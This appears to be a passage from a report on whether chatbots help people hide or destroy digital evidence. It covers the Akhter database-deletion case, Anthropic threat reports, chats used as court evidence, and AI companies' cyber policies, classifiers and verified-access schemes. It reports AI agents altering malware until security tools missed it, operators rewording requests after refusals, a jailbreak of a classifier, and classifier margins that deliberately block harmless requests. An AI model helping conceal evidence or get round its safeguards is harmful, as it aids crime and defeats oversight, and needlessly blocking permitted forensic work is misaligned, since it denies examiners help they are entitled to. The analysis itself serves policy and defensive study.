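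### Models that a company's refusals do not reach

Refusals also protect less when another model will answer. Open-weight models are the clearest case, because anyone can download, modify and run them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two such models with closed ones in 2026. On 70 narrow security tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model almost seven months older, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. Through most of 2025, the gap between open-weight and closed models had been six to ten months.

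Once a model's parameters are public, its maker cannot monitor how people use it, ban anyone or withdraw it. Others can remove the training that makes it refuse requests. Such open-weight models are also cheap to run. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with roughly $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight but did not get as far.

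When closed models gain new abilities, a delay of several months before open-weight models match them is valuable, because defenders can use the closed models to prepare. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. Open-weight models have probably caught up on textbook knowledge of artefacts. AISI did not test forensic knowledge, but leading models could answer most certification questions by 2025, and open-weight models have had far longer than seven months to match them.

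This weakens the case for refusing to explain common artefacts, since a determined person can get the explanation elsewhere. Refusing more dangerous requests can still be useful. The strongest open-weight models need more computing power than an ordinary laptop has, and a person who acts in a panic will probably use whichever chatbot is already open. In the RAND trial, refusals slowed participants down even though they had hours to spare and nothing at stake.

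## Have people used chatbots to hide or destroy evidence?

At least one person has tried. In February 2025 a US government contractor who had just lost his job began deleting federal databases and about three minutes later asked an AI tool how to clear the logs. The indictment against him does not include the tool's answer.

Most of the public record shows that someone asked a chatbot for help, but not whether the answer was usable or harmed an investigation. Prosecutors can prove an attempt by producing the question. To show that the answer harmed an investigation, they would need some idea of what the missing evidence contained.

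### The Akhter case

The contractor was Muneeb Akhter. He and his twin brother Sohaib worked for a Washington company that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies. On 18 February 2025 the company fired both brothers in an online meeting after discovering that Sohaib had a felony conviction. It had cut off Sohaib's access by the end of the meeting, but Muneeb could still connect. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives approximate times for what followed.

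| Time | Alleged event |
|---|---|
| 4:56 pm | Muneeb deletes a first government database |
| 4:58 pm | He deletes a database belonging to the Department of Homeland Security |
| 4:59 pm | He asks an AI tool how to clear system logs after deleting databases |
| 5:14 pm | Sohaib says the authorities will probably raid the house, and Muneeb says he will clean up |
| 5:44 pm | Muneeb asks the tool how to clear the event and application logs on a Windows server |
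| 5:52 pm | He has now deleted about 96 databases |
| 6:22–6:28 pm | He copies about 1,805 files from his work laptop to a USB drive |

According to the indictment, an accomplice wiped both brothers' work laptops three days later. Prosecutors accuse the brothers of using "anti-forensic techniques" to hamper the investigation.

The two questions are good evidence of an attempt, but the evidence about whether the answers helped is indirect. The indictment alleges that the brothers turned to an AI tool when they did not know the database commands they needed, which suggests that the tool was of some use to them. It also alleges that they deleted event logs, but it does not name the tool or connect the deletion to anything the tool told them. Muneeb could have followed the tool's instructions or found others elsewhere. His second question was about a different kind of log, so it does not show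 that the first answer had failed.

Any effect on the investigation is even harder to find. Prosecutors could date events to the minute, including the copying of files from a laptop that was later wiped. The indictment does not explain where those times came from. Some of the data may have survived the wiping, or another system may have held a copy. Ars Technica's *Fired hacker twins forget to end Teams recording, capture own crimes* (2026) reports that the brothers left a recording of the meeting running. That recording, which has nothing to do with artefacts, would explain how the indictment can quote what they said to each other.

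The deleted logs may still have held something that investigators never recovered. More than nine months passed before the authorities arrested the brothers. The US Department of Justice announced the arrests in December 2025 in *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases*. It is unclear from the charges whether missing logs caused any of that delay.

The public lost more than the investigators apparently did. The Record, citing Bloomberg, reported that some agencies had permanently lost every freedom-of-information request from 14 to 18 February, and that another had lost a month's worth. But these losses came from deleting the databases, and the question about logs was irrelevant to that.

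Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. He did not plead guilty to the conspiracy charge, which covered the destruction of records. On 7 May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, trafficking in a password and illegally possessing a firearm, according to the US Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. His sentencing was due on 9 September, but by July the department's case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, listed a sentencing hearing on 16 December 2026 as the next date. None of the convictions required prosecutors to prove what the AI tool had answered.

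Muneeb worked for a software company and had pleaded guilty in 2015 to breaking into a protected computer and obstructing justice. Someone with that background could have found out how to clear a log without a chatbot. If the tool helped him, it was probably by saving time, which matters a lot to someone who might lose access at any moment.

### Concealment in Anthropic's threat reports

A court case begins only after someone comes under suspicion. AI companies can notice misuse earlier because the conversations take place on their own systems. Anthropic has published threat reports on the misuse of Claude since March 2025. Its August 2025 report described a romance-scam bot and a shop for stolen payment cards (Anthropic, 2025).

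The best-known case came a month later, in mid-September 2025, when the company detected an espionage operation by a group that it calls GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing programs and let it work largely by itself. According to Guru and colleagues, the model found and exploited weaknesses in the targets' systems, collected credentials and moved through the victims' networks. People set the overall direction and controlled the final removal of data.

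Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, but their account of the operation does not mention anyone deleting logs. The case is still relevant to how such a deletion could be discovered. When someone asks a chatbot how to clear a log, the chatbot's provider sees only the question and the reply. If an agent cleared the log itself, it would normally send the result back to the model, so the provider could also see whether the step had worked.

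Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several of its cases involve concealment.

| Operation | What the operators concealed | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage against Ukrainian and other European targets by a Russian-speaking group | Malicious programs, from security software | Agents checked whether security products recognised the programs, and altered them until they did not |
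| Data theft and extortion by suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters | Who was behind the activity, by using AI access stolen from a victim | Agents did nearly all the work in one large theft |
| Break-ins at European political parties, media and think tanks by one French-speaking activist | The activist's identity, behind stolen AI access, and a backdoor among a website's ordinary files | Helped develop a new way into websites and ran agents that looked for targets and reviewed code |
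| Propaganda in the Central African Republic by a Russian-speaking operator | Russian direction of a local radio station's news | Wrote stories, contracts and posts, and made the text look less machine-written |

Nearly all of this hides an operation from its victims or audience while it is under way, which would count as hiding or obscuring trails in Rogers's scheme. None of the cyber cases describes anyone deleting logs with Claude's help. The closest Anthropic comes to describing tampering with artefacts is a general remark that people running influence operations removed metadata and codenames before delivering their material. It does not say whether this misled an investigator.

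Stolen access deserves more attention than its place in the table suggests, because it can lead investigators to the wrong person. An API key is a credential that lets a customer's software use a company's model. An attacker who steals one gets free computing power, and the activity appears to come from the key's owner. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key to run attacks for about three weeks. An investigator starting from the AI company's records would have looked first at an innocent customer, just as an investigator of the shared office computer might look first at the wrong employee.

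The espionage group's case is the strongest evidence that a model helped with concealment, because the group's agents had a clear test of success and could keep trying until they passed it. Anthropic warns that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get round detection faster than defenders can build it. However, attackers who evade a scanner may still fail to evade an investigation. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations the group had targeted, learned one operator's alias, and found the operation consistent with public reporting on a known Russian group.

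Other operators were careless. One ShinyHunters affiliate exposed their own server's address and several access tokens. In another case, Anthropic traced an espionage operation to a Chinese city and identified two of the people involved as undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive security.

Claude did not always cooperate. It refused when the operator in the Central African Republic wanted to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. When Claude objected to the political weighting in a scheme for scoring the radio station's staff, the operator kept the scoring but relabelled it in neutral terms. A refusal in a company's records therefore does not mean that the person gave up.

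### Reading the 84% figure

Guru and colleagues found defence evasion in 84.4% of 832 banned accounts, but their breakdown does not show that most malicious users ask Claude to help destroy evidence. In 64.7% of the accounts, people disguised files or code so that security software would not recognise them. In 54.8% they tried to bypass or disable security products, and in 30.3% they hid malicious code inside legitimate programs.

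The article gives no separate figure for removing traces. If the three techniques it lists are the most common, removal appeared in at most about 30% of accounts, and possibly far fewer. Some of the tampering with security products may also have stopped them from recording events, which would leave investigators with less evidence even if nothing was deleted.

Guru and colleagues also found that people used Claude more to prepare attacks than to act inside a victim's network. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used it to move from one machine to another. Intruders leave records on a victim's machine only after they get onto it, so removing logs with Claude's help is probably less common than disguising code. That may change, because requests for help inside networks became more frequent during the year.

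### Who gets noticed

Anthropic finds misuse through automated safeguards, its own investigators and sometimes outsiders. The propaganda case began with a tip from a project that tracks the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary organisation. In its section on influence operations, Anthropic says it loses sight of an operation once it goes live and then relies on public reporting and data from other platforms. The same must be true when somebody closes a chat and acts on an answer about logs.

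The published cases are a small and unusual selection. Anthropic describes those in its September report as the most notable and novel activity it has found, not as typical misuse. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify. They report that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but say better detection may have contributed.

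Threat reports from chatbot companies will tend to overrepresent organised attackers and underrepresent ordinary people with something to hide, because state espionage that runs for weeks is much easier to notice than a single short question. An employee under investigation might ask which records show that a program ran. A trainee forensic examiner might ask the same question, and unless the employee mentions the investigation, nothing in the chat distinguishes the two. Ordinary people probably also gain more than organised attackers from an explanation of forensic artefacts.

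A company also cannot monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a surveillance system that a consultant in Mali built with Claude's help. The system ran on local models, so banning the consultant's account did not affect it. Anthropic's reports also cover only Claude, so they are weak evidence of how people use ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, particularly since someone banned by one company can move to another.

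Court cases are selective in a different way, because they mostly involve people whose concealment failed. Suppose that 100 people ask a chatbot how to remove traces from a work computer. Forty succeed and are never investigated, and five of the other 60 end up in court. The public record would then contain five failures and no successes, and it would be the same if only ten people had succeeded and five still ended up in court. Ars Technica mocked the Akhters for thinking that advice from an AI would keep them out of prison. That is a fair criticism of the Akhters, but journalists can't report on people whose concealment was never discovered.

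So the lack of a proven case in which a chatbot's answer defeated an investigation is weak evidence that it has not happened. The record does show that people have tried to use chatbots this way, and that an attempt can itself become evidence.

### The question as evidence

The missing launch entry on the shared office computer could mean either that the employee had removed it or that they had never run the program. If the employee had asked a chatbot how to remove such an entry an hour after the company announced an inquiry, that chat would be strong evidence that they removed it.

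Muneeb Akhter's questions are useful to prosecutors in the same way. The first came one minute after he allegedly deleted a database, and its wording linked the logs to the deletion. Even if he had cleared every log on the servers, the questions would have remained, because they were stored elsewhere. They resemble the second-order traces that troubled the students in the timestamp experiment, but a question to a chatbot also shows what the person wanted to do.

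Chats have been used in court in many other kinds of case. The Washington Post reviewed public records and local news and found chatbot logs in 12 court cases over two years, according to Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026). In one, somebody who had deleted an email a year earlier asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could still retrieve it. The real number is probably higher, because police and the parties to a lawsuit don't have to present everything they obtain.

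In Florida, prosecutors allege that a man now charged with murdering two students asked ChatGPT about putting a person in a rubbish bag and a dumpster. The San Mateo Daily Journal reports that he asked this in the days before the students went missing. ChatGPT gave no help and replied that this sounded dangerous, according to an affidavit quoted by KRDO, a Colorado television station. He then allegedly asked how anyone would find out. Chats also featured in an arson case over the Los Angeles wildfires and in a 2024 murder trial in Virginia.

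A question to a chatbot can still be misleading evidence of intent. A person who asks whether a deleted email is retrievable may fear that somebody will find it or may want it back. System administrators clear logs for ordinary reasons and ask how to do it. The chat also shows which account was used but not necessarily who typed, since a colleague may have sat down at an unlocked computer. Interpreting a chat therefore depends heavily on timing and context, as in the Akhter case.

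According to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026), investigators obtain chats through phone searches, subpoenas, the exchange of documents in a lawsuit and reports by the AI companies themselves. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments and police in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. That is a tiny number for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but police often need nothing from the company because the conversation is on the suspect's phone.

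OpenAI has also contacted the FBI on its own initiative, about a user in Florida who had repeatedly described plans to harm a former girlfriend. He pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation. The company says it reports users to the police when a reviewer finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A question about clearing logs would rarely meet that standard, so investigators would usually have to look for it themselves.

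### Whether the law protects a chat

American courts have begun to disagree about whether litigants can withhold their chatbot conversations from the other side. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive facing fraud charges, had asked Claude about possible defence strategies and wanted to keep the conversations from the prosecution. On 10 February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled against him, reasoning that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner's lawyers had not told him to consult it.

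On the same day, a federal court in Michigan reached the opposite result for a woman representing herself in a civil case, according to the International Bar Association's *In initial rulings, US federal courts split*. The court treated her ChatGPT conversations as work product, meaning material prepared for litigation that the other side normally cannot demand. The company she was suing argued that she had given up this protection by sharing her thoughts with ChatGPT. According to Crowell & Moring's *Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools*, the court replied that protection ends when material goes to an opponent or is likely to reach one, and that ChatGPT is a tool and not a person.

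The *AI + Emerging Tech Brief* (2026) from NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, presents the two rulings as opposites. They conflict less than that suggests, because the Michigan litigant represented herself and Heppner already had lawyers. Both rulings also concern people preparing a case, so neither offers much protection to someone who asks a chatbot how to destroy records while destroying them.

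### What AI applications leave behind

Examiners are now studying AI applications as they once studied browsers. Forensic Focus' *Digital Forensics Round-Up, August 26 2026* (2026) announced a practitioners' guide to the evidence that OpenAI's business services keep. The guide deals with forensic readiness, covering what the services log, what an organisation has to switch on before an incident, and how quickly the data expires. How long a company keeps conversations limits what anyone can later obtain from it, and also matters when the company gives vetted users wider access.

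Models that run on a person's own computer seem harder to investigate, because no company has a copy of the conversation. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) tested whether they leave evidence on the machine. Murtuza installed and used three popular local-model programs on clean Windows and Linux systems, then examined the disks and memory. In one scenario, an employee processes confidential company documents with a local model, believing that nobody could trace this.

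That belief was unsafe to rely on, because Murtuza recovered users' prompt histories in readable text, detailed logs of which models had run, and distinctive file signatures that let an examiner recognise the software. The three programs differed considerably in what they left behind and where. The study covers only one version of each and assumes that the suspect has not used sophisticated anti-forensics. Its findings will also become outdated, as the findings about Windows launch counters did.

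Deleting a conversation may not remove it either. In *Researchers develop a new forensic tool that can recover deleted AI chats*, Priyadarshini (2026) reported in October that Georgia Tech researchers had recovered deleted conversations from local AI apps and rebuilt them into a working session. A rebuilt session could help an investigator more than scattered fragments, since the meaning of a question often depends on what came before it. As with any recovered data, an examiner would need to show that the reconstruction added nothing to the original.

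These studies partly fill a gap in companies' threat reports, because an investigator who holds a computer can sometimes see what somebody asked a local model on it, which a company cannot. But the investigator needs a reason to seize the computer first, so neither source reveals concealment that nobody suspects.

### The privacy objection

The objection to using chats as evidence is that people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and a search for one incriminating question exposes everything else they said. According to Tech Policy Press' *When Conversations With AI Become Evidence*, ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, and OpenAI reports that over 10% of messages express personal reflections. The OECD's *Private ChatGPT Conversations Used as Evidence in US Court Cases* (2026), an entry in an incident database that does not represent the organisation's official views, classes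 the practice as a harm and lists privacy violations among its effects.

The hardest example comes from a civil lawsuit. A teenager, called R.K.C. in court records, sued four social media companies, saying that their platforms had contributed to his addiction and mental health problems. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a message in which he asked the chatbot to explain his father's remark about a possible million-dollar settlement. A partner at the law firm Morgan & Morgan said that the messages did not affect the outcome, but that a fifteen-year-old may type things into a chatbot without realising that they could end up in an expert's report for the other side.

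OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that conversations with chatbots should have legal protection like that between lawyers and clients. OpenAI would benefit from such a rule, since users would confide more and the company would have fewer demands for data to answer, but this does not make the argument wrong. A stronger objection is that confidentiality for lawyers and doctors comes with professional duties that chatbots do not have. Complete protection would also have prevented investigators from obtaining the two questions Muneeb Akhter asked during the crime, even though they concerned nothing private.

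Limits on the search are better than a ban. Murtuza argues that examiners who recover prompt histories must stay within the original warrant, because the same files may hold medical, financial or other personal details. In the Akhter case, the two questions came 45 minutes apart, so a warrant limited to that evening would have produced both without exposing years of other conversations. But such limits apply only when there is a warrant, and Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told The Washington Post that most people consent when the police ask to look through their phones.

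The objection also applies to people with good reasons to ask about traces. A whistle-blower who wants to know what a work computer records, or someone whose partner monitors their laptop, may word the question much as a suspect would. Some of them will not ask if they expect a court or an employer to read the question one day and assume the worst.

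## What do AI companies allow and forbid?

Anthropic and OpenAI both let their models explain what artefacts record and help investigators look for tampering. Both restrict help with removing traces. Anthropic's list of rules for Claude Fable 5 prohibits anti-forensics as a subject, whereas OpenAI's rules depend more on whether the user has permission and whether they intend harm. Both companies also run verified access schemes, which relax restrictions for users after checking their identity and work. Neither company mentions anti-forensics as permitted work in its public description of its scheme.

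### Layers of control

The outermost layer of control is a written policy that users must accept to use the service. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property", illicit activities in general, and attempts to bypass the company's safeguards. The policy entitles the company to close the account of anyone who breaks it, but it cannot stop anyone from typing a question.

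Developers also train models to refuse some requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives stealing credentials as an example of a clearly malicious request that the company trained a model to decline. Separate AI systems called safety classifiers then check requests or answers and block those in forbidden categories. When Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request to Fable 5, the company told the user and sent the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

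Figures in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) suggest that refusal training stopped nearly all advanced requests for help with attacks, even without classifiers. OpenAI measured how often its models completed such requests, which included building a chain of exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% when OpenAI removed the classifiers for approved defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. The balance between refusal training and classifiers may be different for questions about artefacts.

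AI companies monitor accounts for patterns across many requests. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily suspend access for customers who connect their own software to its models if suspicious activity passes a threshold. The suspension can affect a customer's whole organisation unless it gives each user a separate identifier. Without these identifiers, a forensic laboratory could lose access because of one examiner's case. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, which is mainly about violence, describes automated detection followed by review by trained staff.

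Monitoring can catch someone who asks a series of questions that each look innocent, but it may come too late. In the Akhter case, a review the next day might have helped investigators but could not have saved the databases.

Verified access is the last layer, and it works in the opposite direction, by loosening the others for approved users.

### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic's list sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories for Fable 5's classifiers.

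| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malicious software, data theft, anti-forensics, log tampering | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known users |
| Low-risk dual use | Research in public sources, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
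| Benign use | Log analysis, incident response, education, textbook security practices | Allow, apart from mistaken blocks |

The benign category covers most of what a forensic examiner does, including threat hunting (searching systems for intruders that no alert has revealed) and working out what a malicious program does. It also covers certifications and discussion of security practices that are taught in schools or described in textbooks and on Wikipedia. A question about what the per-user launch record contains should therefore be allowed.

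Anthropic prohibits defence evasion, which includes anti-forensics, log tampering and ways of getting past security software. It says that prohibited uses offer attackers far more than they offer defenders, but admits that some, including defence evasion, are "used regularly by defenders". It says it prohibits these because they can do great harm and are common in real attacks.

That admission is in tension with Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, which describes prohibited uses as activities with "little to no legitimate defensive application". This description fits ransomware better than anti-forensics. The researchers at Erlangen needed forged disks to find out whether analysts could recognise them, and people who test forensic software need altered records to check whether it detects them.

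The argument from real attacks is also weaker for removing traces than for other kinds of defence evasion, because the figures from Guru and colleagues don't show that people often use Claude to delete logs.

Anthropic doesn't define anti-forensics in the list, so the line between it and general IT work, which Anthropic classes as benign, is unclear. An administrator with a full disk and an employee who has just heard about an inquiry might use the same words to ask for help deleting logs, and a classifier given only those words cannot apply a definition that depends on intent.

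The post containing the list is undated but must have appeared in the first days of July 2026, because it mentions that Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, and SecurityBrief UK reported on the list on 3 July. Anthropic warned at the time that the classifiers might change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, describes additional safeguards against certain cybersecurity tasks, so the general approach outlasted Fable 5. It is unclear whether the four specific categories still apply to Fable 5.1 and later models.

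### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls this zone the "safety margin". A classifier sometimes judges a harmful request to be slightly less dangerous than it is, and the margin means the request is still blocked. The margin also limits minor jailbreaks, because someone who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only the harmless requests in the margin.

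For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch, then tightened the safeguards further after researchers at Amazon found a way to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government responded to their report with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says that the new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and that less capable models could already do everything in the report.

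A wide margin can block many harmless requests for each extra person it stops from hiding something. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10,000 people ask about deleted records and 100 of them want to hide something. A narrow margin blocks 90 of those 100 and 1% of the other 9,900, which is 99 harmless requests. A wider margin blocks 99 of the 100 but also 10% of the others, which is 990 harmless requests. The wider margin therefore stops nine more people who want to hide something and blocks 891 more harmless requests, or 99 for each extra person stopped.

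That might be a good trade if each of the nine would otherwise have received a working attack on a hospital, but not if each would have received a description from a forensic manual. Harmful requests are probably a small share of all questions about artefacts, and a general answer usually does modest harm. Both points favour a narrow margin for this subject.

Benign requests about detecting tampering are probably the most likely to be blocked, because an examiner who asks how to recognise a falsified timestamp uses much the same vocabulary as someone who wants to falsify one. Sending blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, reduces the harm, since it could probably explain a common artefact about as well as Fable 5. An examiner in the middle of a long investigation loses more, because the rest of the work may need the stronger model.

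### OpenAI's rules on evasion

The terms of OpenAI's verified access scheme include a Cyber Abuse Policy. In the version in force in August 2026, cyber abuse includes unauthorised access, data theft, destructive software and "evasion". The policy exempts defensive, educational, research and privacy-protective uses, as well as incident response and authorised security testing. These exemptions apply only if the activity does not enable real-world harm, target live systems without authorisation or provide "actionable assistance for abuse".

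OpenAI does not define evasion there. If it uses the word as MITRE does, the policy covers someone who clears logs after a break-in. The privacy exemption could cover someone who wants to remove records from their own laptop because a partner monitors it. Anthropic's four categories have no similar exemption, although a classifier might treat a simple request like this as general IT.

By November, OpenAI's overview of the scheme used a shorter definition of cyber abuse. It covers compromising the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system, and includes dual-use activities done with malicious intent or without proper authorisation. Muneeb Akhter's alleged deletion of government databases clearly fits, because his employer had just fired him. An employee who removes a launch record from the shared office computer probably also exceeds their authorisation.

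Wiping one's own laptop before the police arrive is harder to classify. Cybersecurity rules mostly protect a computer's owner, but here the owner is the suspect and needs nobody's permission to change the machine. Whether this counts as cyber abuse therefore depends on how OpenAI interprets malicious intent. OpenAI's general ban on illicit activities would still apply wherever destroying evidence is a crime.

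### From refusing requests to grading answers

OpenAI also publishes a *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave. The first version, from May 2024, discussed a dual-use problem very like the one with artefacts. It said the model should refuse to give tips on shoplifting but should answer a user who asks which shoplifting methods a shop owner should watch for, even though a thief could ask the same question and use the answer. OpenAI considered this misuse by the user rather than a fault in the model, and could deal with it through the user's account.

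By the same reasoning, a model should explain how investigators detect an altered record, even though someone hiding evidence could learn from the explanation what to avoid. It should refuse anyone who says they want to alter the record to mislead an inquiry. Examiners can then get answers to ordinary questions, but so can someone hiding evidence who doesn't say why they are asking.

OpenAI introduced "safe completions" with GPT-5 in August 2025. This training method judges the model's answer more than the apparent intent behind the question. Earlier refusal training had mostly taught models either to comply fully or to refuse. In the new method's reinforcement learning stage, the model's reward for an answer is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score.

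With invented scores between 0 and 1, the effect on a question about removing a record might look like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Explanation of the record and why organisations protect it | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Because the scores are multiplied together, a very helpful answer still scores low if it is unsafe, and so does a bare refusal. This suits dual-use subjects, since the model can give the part of an answer that serves investigators without having to determine who is asking. However, an examiner who needs a precise answer may receive general advice and not realise that the answer was limited for safety. A patient person might also combine several safe answers into something less safe, which grading each answer separately would not prevent.

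### Google and an open-weight developer

Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy (December 2024) is much more general. It forbids using Google's models for illegal activities or to compromise the security of other people's services, for example with malicious software. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Explaining an artefact breaks none of these rules, but removing one breaks them if it furthers a crime or interferes with somebody else's system.

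Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.1, the open-weight model that Sharma and colleagues adapted for forensics, similarly forbids furthering illegal activity, creating malicious software and impairing the integrity or operation of a computer system. The main difference is enforcement. Meta offers a separate safety classifier, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave it out, so little beyond the licence terms restrains a determined user.

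### Three requests compared

None of these rules settles every question about artefacts, so the table below applies their general wording to three requests.

| Company | What does this artefact record? | How do examiners detect tampering with it? | How can I remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Fable 5 list) | Benign | Benign, but at risk from the safety margin | Prohibited if it counts as anti-forensics or log tampering |
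| OpenAI | Allowed | Allowed as defensive work or education | Depends on authorisation, purpose and how actionable the answer is |
| Google | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden if it furthers a crime or harms another's system |
| Meta (Llama 3.1) | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden if it furthers a crime or impairs a system |

The companies agree on the first two requests and differ on the third. Anthropic's approach is easier to enforce, because a classifier can recognise the subject of a request more reliably than its purpose. The other companies' rules are fairer to people with good reasons to remove records, but someone has to work out those reasons, usually from very little information. Linder and colleagues criticise bans on whole topics as well as refusals based only on intent.

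The comparison is limited because Anthropic's list describes what its classifiers should block, while the entries for Google and Meta come from policies that users agree to. A company with a permissive policy may still train its models to refuse requests that the policy allows.

### Who can get verified access

OpenAI began its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 and now calls it Daybreak. OpenAI argued that a request to find flaws in code can come from someone who wants to fix them or someone who wants to exploit them. Knowing who is asking helps to tell the two apart. OpenAI added in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access should increase with trust, validation and safeguards.

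Anthropic's scheme originally had one level of access, which covered its Opus and Sonnet models. Three tiers replaced it in October, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). They also cover Claude Mythos, a version of Anthropic's strongest public model that has fewer safeguards than Fable.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, improving detection, checking software flaws |
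| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, imitating attackers, building offensive tools |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, code review, checking repairs |
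| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development, controlled research on flaws |

Most forensic work falls under Defense Access or Daybreak Blue. An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants also describe their security work, and organisations confirm that they have certain protections against account theft. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days.

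For Red Team Access, Anthropic requires background checks on staff and evidence of experience, such as professional certifications, published research or a redacted test report. It reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

OpenAI requires individuals who want Daybreak Blue access to be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Approval reduces refusals on some models, but as of November, OpenAI still applied its standard safeguards to Blue users of its newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and relaxed them only for Red users. Since individuals cannot normally apply for Red, an independent examiner has to choose between the strongest model and one that refuses less.

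Verified users also give up some privacy. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its scheme, except organisations that are already exempt, so that it can look for misuse. It plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. OpenAI's Daybreak approval does not include an agreement to keep no data, which OpenAI handles separately. Retention can apply to ordinary users too. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that anyone using Fable had to accept 30 days of retention.

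Retention can create legal problems for forensic examiners. Their prompts may contain private messages from a suspect's phone or confidential company records, which a court order or contract may forbid them to share. An examiner can avoid this problem by asking only general questions or by running a model such as ForensicLLM locally. Retention also creates a record of the examiner's questions, which a defence lawyer might later want to see.

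### Does any tier permit anti-forensics?

The public descriptions do not settle whether verified users can get help with anti-forensics, though the answer for Anthropic's scheme was fairly clear in July 2026. Verification lifted blocks on high-risk dual-use work on Opus and Sonnet, but prohibited uses stayed blocked for everyone. If Anthropic classified anti-forensics as a prohibited use for those models, as it did for Fable 5, even verified users could not get help with it.

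The October rules are less clear about anti-forensics. Anthropic now lists some activities that it prohibits in every tier, including mass destruction of data, extortion and any request with stated malicious intent. Anti-forensics is not among the prohibited or the permitted activities, but the list of prohibitions only gives examples. Red Team Access covers imitating real attackers, who sometimes remove logs, so a team could reasonably argue that an authorised exercise should include removing logs, though Anthropic's reviewers might not agree.

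OpenAI's position is similar. Daybreak Red covers authorised tests that imitate attackers, and the Cyber Abuse Policy exempts authorised testing from its ban on evasion if the testing meets the policy's conditions. OpenAI does not mention anti-forensics for either tier. A red team that wants to test whether a company's examiners would notice missing logs has a stronger case for permission than anyone else, but it would be wise to ask OpenAI first.

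Forensic researchers fit the tiers less well. Preparing a disk with altered records for a training course is defensive work that requires an offensive technique. Defense Access covers the purpose but perhaps not the technique, while Red Team Access is for organisations whose testing teams attack systems. The evidence Anthropic accepts from testing firms includes credits for finding software flaws and accreditation for penetration testing. A forensic laboratory may have neither, even if its examiners are skilled.

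### Police work and forensic suppliers

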